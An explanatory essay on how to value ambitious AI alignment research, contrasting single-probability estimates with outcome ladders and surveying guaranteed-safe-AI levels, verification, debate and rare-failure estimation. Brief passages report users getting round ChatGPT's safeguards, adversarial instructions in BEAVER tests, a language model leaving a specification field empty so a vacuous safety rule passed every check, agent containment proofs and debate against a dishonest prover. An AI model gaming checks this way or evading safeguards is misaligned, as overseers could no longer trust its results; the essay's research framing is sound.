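# Graded outcomes and continuous payoffs in valuing ambitious alignment research

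## What does a single probability of success leave out?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than the people overseeing them, pursue what their developers and users intend. Much alignment research improves methods that AI companies already use. Ambitious alignment research aims for a complete or very strong solution to making advanced AI safe, and has a low chance of fully achieving it. Anyone deciding whether to fund such work, or spend years doing it, needs to estimate its value. A common shortcut is to multiply the probability that the project succeeds by the value of success, which treats every other outcome as worth nothing.

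The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, does work of this kind. Its researchers want to explain a neural network's behaviour mechanistically, by deriving what the network will do from its internal computation instead of extrapolating from outputs they have already seen. They hope to use these explanations to predict how a model will behave in situations that training didn't cover, and then to train models against those predictions. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the group has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also guessed that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presented ARC's plan as a backup for that case.

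Ambitious mechanistic interpretability, a related agenda, aims to fully understand how neural networks work. Leo Gao, who defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), concedes that this might not be possible. The sums at stake can still be large. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. This was its largest AI safety grant to date.

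Funders who accept long odds usually reason from expected value, the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One would prevent 500 premature deaths for certain. The other would have a 90% chance of preventing none and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the funder rates them as equally promising. Holden Karnofsky set out this policy in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. He was willing to back work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that a list of famous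 successes may suffer from survivorship bias. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its own estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which is a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

### The binary model

The binary model is the simplest way to put a number on such a bet. A project succeeds fully with probability *p* and produces value *V*, or it fails and produces nothing. If it costs *C*, in the same units as *V*, then

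expected value = *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*

and the project is worth *pV* − *C* on balance.

Even these few inputs take care to estimate. At an Oxford conference in 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt presented a way to estimate the value of research. In an overview of that work, he points out that somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward, and *V* should be the value of having it sooner. The cost *C* also includes the other work that researchers could have done. When Dan Braun thanked researchers whose ambitious safety projects had not worked out, in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), a commenter writing as Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something else. Buck was glad that ARC had made its attempt, given what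 people knew at the outset. The binary model can represent both judgments with different values of *p*, *V* and *C*.

Assigning zero value to anything short of full success is harder to defend, and funders do not really believe it. Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that the ideal would be to assign a probability to each imaginable outcome. In practice, he asked how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and used the answer as a proxy for its importance. Coefficient Giving still uses that approximation but says it looks for projects "where even partial success could be highly valuable", a preference the formula has no term for.

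Funders also see some value in projects that fall short of their goals. Coefficient Giving says that its grants for gene drives against malaria have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. In Britain, section 3 of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows ARIA, a public research funder, to give particular weight to work with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. In the Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2022), the responsible government department said it expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its goals in full. It also expected value from the failures, since researchers who miss a goal may partly solve a scientific problem that has wider uses. ARIA had not yet funded anything, so these expectations are weak evidence of how much a failed programme yields, but they do show that the people who designed ARIA considered more than two outcomes.

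A negative result can have value too. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), Resolution says it aims to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment, or else find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. A binary model that counts only "alignment solved" as success would assign the second result zero value, even though it is one of Resolution's stated aims.

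ARC's own figures show why the missing outcomes matter to an outsider. Christiano expects the group's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the work either succeeds or achieves nothing, a 10% chance of success and an expected reduction of 0.4 percentage points imply that full success would reduce the risk by 4 points. But the 0.4 also includes "other smaller paths to impact" and depends on how far ARC's work now raises the probability of success, and Christiano gives no breakdown. A reader who would put the chance of success at 1% rather than 10% therefore can't tell whether to cut the 0.4 to 0.04 or to something much closer to the original, because that depends on how much the smaller paths contribute.

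A single probability also leaves out what counts as success. The 10% refers to finding an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, including those trained on real-world data, that gives estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. ARC is a long way from this. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the group cannot yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, would be "a huge milestone". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a member of the group, sets out the ingredients of the full plan, and progress on them is uneven. For one simple type of network with random weights, ARC has a method that estimates average output more efficiently than random sampling does. The group has recently spent very little time on the question of what a system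 should be aligned to. Two funders who agree about what will happen could still give very different probabilities of success for the same project if one would call an explanation of AlgZoo a success and the other would call it a failure.

### Ladders and distributions

An outcome ladder deals with this by listing more outcomes. It is an ordered list of possible results, from nothing usable to the full goal. Each step is a tier, and a tier needs a definition that an outsider could check. "Moderate progress" will not do, because two people can give it the same probability and mean different things. "An explanation of every AlgZoo model that passes a stated test" is much better. Each tier *i* has a probability *pᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, and the calculation becomes a sum:

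expected value = *p₁v₁* + *p₂v₂* + … + *pₙvₙ*

Each probability is the chance that a given tier is the highest the project reaches, so the outcomes don't overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%. The binary model is the special case with two tiers, one of which is worth nothing.

A payoff distribution is a probability distribution over how much value a project produces, so the value can be any amount instead of one of the ladder's few levels. If *f*(*v*) is the probability density at value *v*, the expected value is the integral ∫ *v f*(*v*) d*v*. This is useful because results within a single tier can differ enormously. A proof about one company's system that arrives after the system's retirement belongs to the same tier as a proof about every leading system that arrives in time, so the ladder gives both the same value. If that value is the true average for the tier, the ladder and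 the distribution have the same expected value, and the distribution adds only information about the spread. But people tend to enter a typical value instead of an average one, and the two diverge when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large outcomes account for much of the expected value.

### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical research agenda that seeks guarantees about the behaviour of advanced AI. Its numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates for any real programme. A component-level success is one working part of the larger plan, such as a tool or a verified piece of software, without the rest. The unit of value is the worth of a typical component-level success. A restricted setting is a small model, a narrow task or a simplified problem. A partial guarantee is a proof or bound on a system's behaviour that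 is weaker or rests on more assumptions than the researchers wanted.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| A component | 22% | 1 | 0.22 |
| A result in a restricted setting | 12% | 5 | 0.60 |
| A partial guarantee for deployed systems | 5% | 40 | 2.00 |
| The full goal | 1% | 1,000 | 10.00 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **12.82** |

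The binary model uses only the row for the full goal and gives 1% × 1,000 = 10, before costs. The ladder gives 12.82, because the three intermediate tiers add 2.82. Leaving them out would undervalue the agenda by 22%, but that error is small next to the uncertainty in the 1% itself. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of solving a problem of this kind from a 0.8% chance, and that difference changes the result by 2 units, nearly as much as the intermediate tiers add.

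So far the binary model looks like a decent approximation. Now suppose the evaluator becomes more pessimistic about the full goal and cuts its probability from 1% to 0.1%. The probability of "nothing usable" rises from 60% to 60.9%, and the intermediate tiers stay the same.

| Invented example | Full goal at 1% | Full goal at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary model | 10 | 1 |
| Intermediate tiers | 2.82 | 2.82 |
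| Ladder | 12.82 | 3.82 |
| Intermediate share of the ladder's total | 22% | 74% |

The binary estimate falls by a factor of ten, and the ladder's falls by a factor of about 3.4. The intermediate tiers still contribute 2.82 units, but that is now 74% of the expected value, and the binary model leaves it out. Their share is 2.82 / (2.82 + *pV*), where *p* and *V* are the probability and value of the full goal, so it is largest when *pV* is small. In this example, they supply more than half of the total once the chance of the full goal drops below 0.282%. A low probability alone doesn't make their share large. If the full goal were worth 10,000 units instead of 1,000, a 0.1% chance of it would again contribute 10 units, and the intermediate share would return to 22%.

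A loose definition of success produces a much bigger error in the other direction. If success means yielding anything useful, the agenda has a 40% chance of it. An evaluator who mistakes that for the chance of achieving the full goal, and multiplies it by the full goal's value, gets 400, about 31 times the ladder's figure.

The ladder also has a weakness, because most of its correction depends on two guesses about the partial guarantee, a 5% chance and a value of 40. These produce 2.00 of the 2.82 units from the intermediate tiers. If a partial guarantee were worth 4 units, the intermediate tiers would add only 1.02, or about 9% of the total with the full goal at 1%. And if incomplete solutions to alignment are worth nothing, as some critics hold, every intermediate value is zero and the ladder gives the same answer as the binary model.

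## How can a safety guarantee be partly achieved?

In the invented example, most of the value of the intermediate tiers comes from a partial guarantee for deployed systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes in unusual detail what such a guarantee could consist of. It starts from the fact that testing can miss serious failures. According to the paper, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

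"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that powerful AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, using the world model to work out the effects of its outputs.

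A hypothetical AI controls the chlorine dose at a water-treatment plant. The world model predicts how each dose changes the water, the specification says that chlorine must stay within the legal range, and the verifier puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI's doses make it go outside that range. In the paper's notation, π is the AI's rule for choosing actions and *m* is the world model. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score, ψ(π, *m*). The calculation represents the real plant only through *m*, so a proof without errors can still be wrong about the plant.

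### Three scales

Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues give each its own scale. The scale for world models has six levels.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the training data and the system's design contain the assumptions implicitly |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it takes human-made models seriously enough |
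| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None: the specification has to hold in every possible world |

At the water plant, a neural network trained on sensor logs would be Level 1. A causal model of flow and chemistry that water engineers had fully checked would be Level 3. Level 4 replaces the engineers' judgment with a proof that the model leaves out nothing physics allows. Level 5 suits only properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as "the controller never sends a command above this dose". One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with.

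The scale for specifications has eight levels.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of people judges safety by intuition and preference |
| 2 | Instructions in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
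| 5 | A specification built from parts that AI wrote and humans audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The instruction "Keep the water safe to drink", given to a language model to interpret, is Level 2. A fixed range for chlorine is Level 3. A formula requiring that nobody falls ill from the water, with a trained network deciding what counts as illness, is Level 4. Level 6 would need a formal definition of every way the plant could hurt someone.

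The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, and its lower half consists of increasingly thorough testing. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. At Level 1 engineers test whatever cases they think of, and at Level 2 they use a standard set, which makes systems comparable. Level 3 uses test templates filled in at random. At Level 4 an automated tool picks new inputs based on how the system responded to earlier ones, and at Level 5 the tool also uses the system's internal states.

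At Level 6 the tests would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 7 tests would too, but they search the most worrying areas first. At either level, the engineers can't tell how accurate their risk estimate is when they stop. If the plant fails only when a storm coincides with a broken sensor, a week of testing may never produce both, and the estimated risk will be too low by an unknown amount. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound, so the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the stated figure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for humans to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that nobody could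 read.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, stresses the difference between an estimate and a bound in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). "We currently expect a risk of 1%, and more computing would make that figure more trustworthy" is a Level 6 or 7 result. "The risk is at most 1%" is a sound bound, which stays true even if the engineers stop work today.

An unfinished search can still give a bound on the probability that a language model responds acceptably to a prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the model's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and uses a fixed checker to label each complete response acceptable or not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the search has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with 5%. The other 25% is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable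 response is between 70% and 95%. Further search narrows this range, which is correct whenever the search stops.

### Four ways to fall short

A project that aims for a strong guarantee and misses might still produce a looser bound, a less trustworthy world model, a narrower specification or a shorter time span. The paper has scales for only the first three, and improving one does not make up for a weakness in another. For example, a Level 9 bound calculated with a black-box simulator is rigorous for the simulator but may not hold in the real world.

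Narrow specifications may be the easiest to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They expect "quick partial successes" of this kind to be useful even if the most ambitious versions of their programme fail.

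A safety guarantee weakens over time because errors in the world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an invented ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 100 steps in about eight hours and 1,000 in three and a half days. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Alternatively, Ammann describes proving only that the AI keeps the plant in a state from which a simpler backup controller could recover, which requires a proof covering just a few steps ahead.

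### A bound of 1 in 10,000

Suppose researchers prove that an AI system has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm on each run, and that the world model behind the proof has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. Both figures are invented. If the model is right, the bound holds. If it is wrong, the proof says nothing, and the probability of harm could be anything up to 100%. So

P(harm on a run) ≤ 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.050095

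or about 5%, which is 500 times the proven figure. The researchers can still say that they are 95% confident the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per run. They can't say that the overall risk is 1 in 10,000.

| Invented case | Highest possible risk of harm on one run |
|---|---|
| Bound of 1 in 10,000, 5% chance that the model is wrong | 5.01% |
| Bound of 1 in 1,000,000, 5% chance that the model is wrong | 5.00% |
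| Bound of 1 in 10,000, 1% chance that the model is wrong | 1.01% |
| Bound of 1 in 10,000, 5% chance that the model is wrong, harm then at most 1% likely | 0.06% |

Making the proof a hundred times stronger barely lowers the risk of a single run, because most of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the model is wrong. A stronger proof helps more when a system runs often, because a wrong model is wrong for every run, so the 5% counts only once, while the risk the proof allows adds up. Over 1,000 runs, a bound of 1 in 10,000 per run allows up to a 10% chance of at least one harmful run even if the model is right, which puts the overall ceiling at 14.5%. A bound of 1 in 1,000,000 lowers that ceiling to 5.1%.

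People have made the same argument about physics experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's mention of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in remarks about the Large Hadron Collider. It argues that the upper bound on the risk comes almost entirely from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, which is perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) had already called for risk estimates that allow for errors in theory, models and calculation. It also discusses the worry that this reasoning could forbid anything, since nobody can disprove every risk of dropping a pencil.

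The last row of the table suggests an answer to that worry. The 5% ceiling comes from assuming that harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, but there are other good reasons to think a pencil is very unlikely to cause harm. Such reasons are harder to find for a capable AI system in circumstances its designers failed to model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a backup if any appear. A good monitor moves a system from the table's first row towards its last.

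### What the levels leave out

The levels rank approaches by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented". The ranking doesn't account for how likely anyone is to implement them, and Level 7 of the specification scale may well be impossible. It also shows only the order of the levels, not how much reaching each one would be worth, so the step from Level 8 to Level 9 could matter far more than the step from 9 to 10.

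The three scales can also be combined in 6 × 8 × 11 = 528 ways, and most pairs of combinations can't be ranked from their levels alone. One project might produce a sound bound that relies on a black-box simulator, and another might test a system thoroughly against a fully audited model. Which is better depends on how much anyone trusts the simulator. It also depends on which system the guarantee covers and how many developers adopt it, which none of the scales measures.

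An evaluator can still use the framework to define a tier. An outsider could check "a partial guarantee for deployed systems" once the evaluator specifies the system, the property, the bound, the assumptions and the period. The 5% probability and the 40 units in the invented example have to come from outside the framework.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics doubt that researchers can write an adequate specification. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a definition of harm as a starting point. Every outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which is roughly what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some other action would have led to a better one. For example, using invented numbers, if a chlorine dose leads to an outcome worth 0.5, another dose would have led to 0.9,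 and the default is 0.8, then the dose caused harm. If the default were 0.4, the same dose with the same outcome would not count as harmful. Somebody has to choose these numbers and trace the effects of each action through a complex world, which the paper calls "to put it mildly, a challenge".

They also accept that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues there is no fixed target to specify, because human values vary, conflict and change, partly under AI's influence. He grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

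Ammann replies that a specification can mark certain states as off limits in a particular setting, such as an electrical grid or a supply chain, without having to capture human preferences. Most other approaches to AI safety also face a gap between what people mean and what they specify, and here at least outsiders can read the specification and object to it. This argument is persuasive for a water plant, but it considerably narrows where the approach applies. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She also describes it as a way to contain advanced AI and get useful work out of it safely, without trying to shape the AI's goals.

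### Can anyone model the physical world?

The other main criticism concerns the world model. A critic whom Ammann quotes points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its onboard software, not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model just moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He also thinks even small language models have far too many weights for verification tools. His main example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

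Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Researchers could check each of a virus's proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of its proteins could get it into a cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require a simulation of the human body.

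Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He agreed that verifying the internals of large language models is impractical, and proposed a gatekeeper that checks a proof about each output before the output can affect the world. For DNA synthesis, a safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. That is much easier to prove because it leaves the biology to the board. The 2024 paper includes a more demanding version, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Either machine could be described as "provably safe", so an evaluator needs to know which one a project has promised.

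Hatfield-Dodds was unconvinced, and in the same comment thread he called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also said that monitoring a deployed system would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantee in the 1 in 10,000 example depends on a world model, so monitoring is obviously useful there. Another of his complaints is more damaging to an optimistic valuation. He says that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, and about general-purpose AI when arguing that they are important. Anyone who takes the probability from the first argument and the value from the second makes the mistake that produced 400 units in the invented example.

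### How far anyone has got

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) concluded that current quantitative and formal methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to this joint statement of research priorities.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound method never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. The limit applies to the hardest cases, and the paper accepts that many individual properties are easy to verify. Researchers who want a partial guarantee can keep soundness and give up completeness, but their method will then sometimes fail to reach a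 verdict on a safe system.

BEAVER makes that trade, leaving a prompt "open" when its bounds are too wide to decide. Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters to check for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. Its bounds are sound in the Level 9 sense, but they apply only to a model's text, with no world model to predict what the text would lead to. They also depend on the checker's accuracy. Much of what it proved was unfavorable to the models. When the researchers placed adversarial instructions around requests, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of those contexts were risky, for every model and every task.

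In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small software framework through which an AI agent acts on a computer, rather than the AI itself. Their proof allows the AI to request any action that the framework recognises. Whatever it requests, the framework reads files only inside a permitted folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. A more capable model therefore can't weaken this guarantee by choosing cleverer actions. However, the proof assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, and it doesn't cover deception or false statements.

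The project also shows how a proof can succeed without protecting anything. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications, and in one variant the model was also given the program's code. Where the template for the safety rules didn't fit the program, that model left a field empty. The rule about that field was then true because it had nothing to apply to, and the specification passed the verifier and all three of the researchers' quality checks.

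Both projects got their guarantees without having to predict the outside world. Engineers have built adequate world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, which operate in well-understood conditions, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI that deals directly with people or the economy. Machine learning would have to supply those models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early work on learned models with measurable errors, but still describes formally verifiable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents.

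## What is a result worth if it holds only for small models or one component?

In the invented example, a result in a restricted setting is worth 5 units and a component is worth 1, although neither makes a deployed AI system safe. Some of that value is immediate because people can already use the result. The rest depends on whether the result ever extends to frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time.

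### A proof about the largest of four numbers

Researchers can prove how accurate a neural network is if it is small enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 151 tiny networks that the researchers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each was a transformer, the design behind modern language models, but with only one layer. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible inputs right. The researchers then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy was at least a certain figure.

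The most obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the number of inputs by 64. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the network works. The weight it gives a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number rises by one, so the largest number dominates, and the network then copies it to the output. The researchers used the network's structure to show that they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network gets certain of these inputs right, it must also get the more varied inputs right.

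| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts of the calculation with cheaper worst-case limits | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Without one algebraic trick, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, and some of the 102 proof strategies guaranteed almost nothing. One cause was that small approximation errors in different parts of the network could in principle reinforce each other. They mostly didn't, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to allow for the possibility.

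This happened in a network with one layer. A useful proof about a frontier model would have to control such errors across many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small, and they suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case proofs. ARC, which funded the project, takes that approach in its own research.

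Compact proofs may still be useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to score any explanation of how a network works, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. The evidence for this is only suggestive. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the accuracy of one key approximation accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

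### Failures too rare to observe

A language model that fails once in a billion inputs will probably look perfect in testing, but it could fail regularly once millions of people use it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such probabilities for transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice to come next. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

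Importance sampling generates inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then corrects for this bias. If an input is 1,000 times more common than it should be, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal state instead. The best version splits the internal state from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

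Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling on small models, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and developers already search for such inputs and train models on them. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example, so it might work where the search is hopeless. For instance, a model could compute a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code would be practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy. Activation extrapolation could be the more valuable method at scale, even though it came second on small models.

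Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in Wu and Hilton's original comparison, which had adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would know those probabilities for a real system. Parulekar and Liu proposed a way to score the raw estimates, and a new method that approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Five steps that each have a 10% probability, for example, give a probability of 1 in 100,000. They tested the method on models the same size as those Wu and Hilton had used almost two years earlier. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older extrapolation method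 could do better because it tends to overestimate.

ARC itself had moved to simpler networks by then, according to a summary of its talk *Low probability estimation*. It wanted a method that works from the network's structure, without running the network on examples, and is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind such an estimate could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm can use it.

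*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its mean, its spread and finer features of its shape. To reach a given accuracy ε in a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof covers wide networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, and requires ε to be small.

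In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. It did even better on rare events. When a probability is 100 times smaller than one over the number of samples, sampling gives almost no information about it, but the algorithm sometimes estimated it to within 30% using a similar amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

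The main obstacle is training. The algorithm assumes that the finer a statistical detail is, the less it matters, which is reasonable for random weights. But training can make particular details very important, and a method for trained networks would have to find them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step to trained networks still missing and likely to be much harder.

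Trained networks can be much harder to understand than random ones, even when they are tiny. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In one with 432 parameters, researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do and used the idea to build a more accurate network by hand, but they couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. Yet ARC's algorithm handles the random networks with a width of 256, which have about 328,000 parameters, more than 700 times as many as the 432-parameter network. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how close a result is to frontier systems.

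### A theorem that doesn't depend on model size

Some results apply to models of any size, as long as certain assumptions hold. Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. One AI breaks its answer into smaller claims, a second AI challenges it, and the argument continues until a person can check a single small claim. But a dishonest debater can break a false answer into claims that nobody can check. Suppose it says that a very large number is prime. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but both AIs may be unable to find out which.

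*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the second AI only has to give each claim a probability. The first AI, the prover, earns rewards by correctly saying that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither AI knows which, the second AI can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover then has little to gain from hiding the flaw.

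The paper proves that an honest prover can win against any opponent under two main assumptions: the prover knows the answers to the smaller claims, and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority result stays the same when a few turn out to be flawed. A long argument in which every step is essential may not be stable enough. The protection against a dishonest prover needs neither assumption, but it holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a rare and disastrous mistake.

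To use this result for frontier systems, developers would need stable arguments for the questions they care about, reliable human judgments of the final claims, and a training method that reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes. Computation could also be a problem, because the paper's upper limit on the second AI's work grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per step. For an argument about as stable as the drug example, keeping the final error rate the same also makes this limit grow more than sixteenfold with each extra round. The computation actually needed could be much lower, but the paper gives no experiments that would show this.

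An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake. An evaluator should therefore leave some room for error even in the setting where a result supposedly holds.

### A verified helicopter

DARPA, a US military research agency, started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012 to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. A red team of professional hackers tested them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how the red team got into an ordinary quadcopter through its video camera. The quadcopter's communications were encrypted, but access through the camera let the team replace the encryption keys and fly the aircraft back to their own base.

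The programme's solution relied on seL4, a microkernel. This is the small core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program can use and which programs can communicate. A formal proof shows that seL4's code does what its specification requires, assuming the hardware works as expected. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, with 11 of those person-years spent on the proof itself and the rest on tools and methods. The quadcopter had about 100,000 lines of code. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving all of it correct would have taken around 126 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code.

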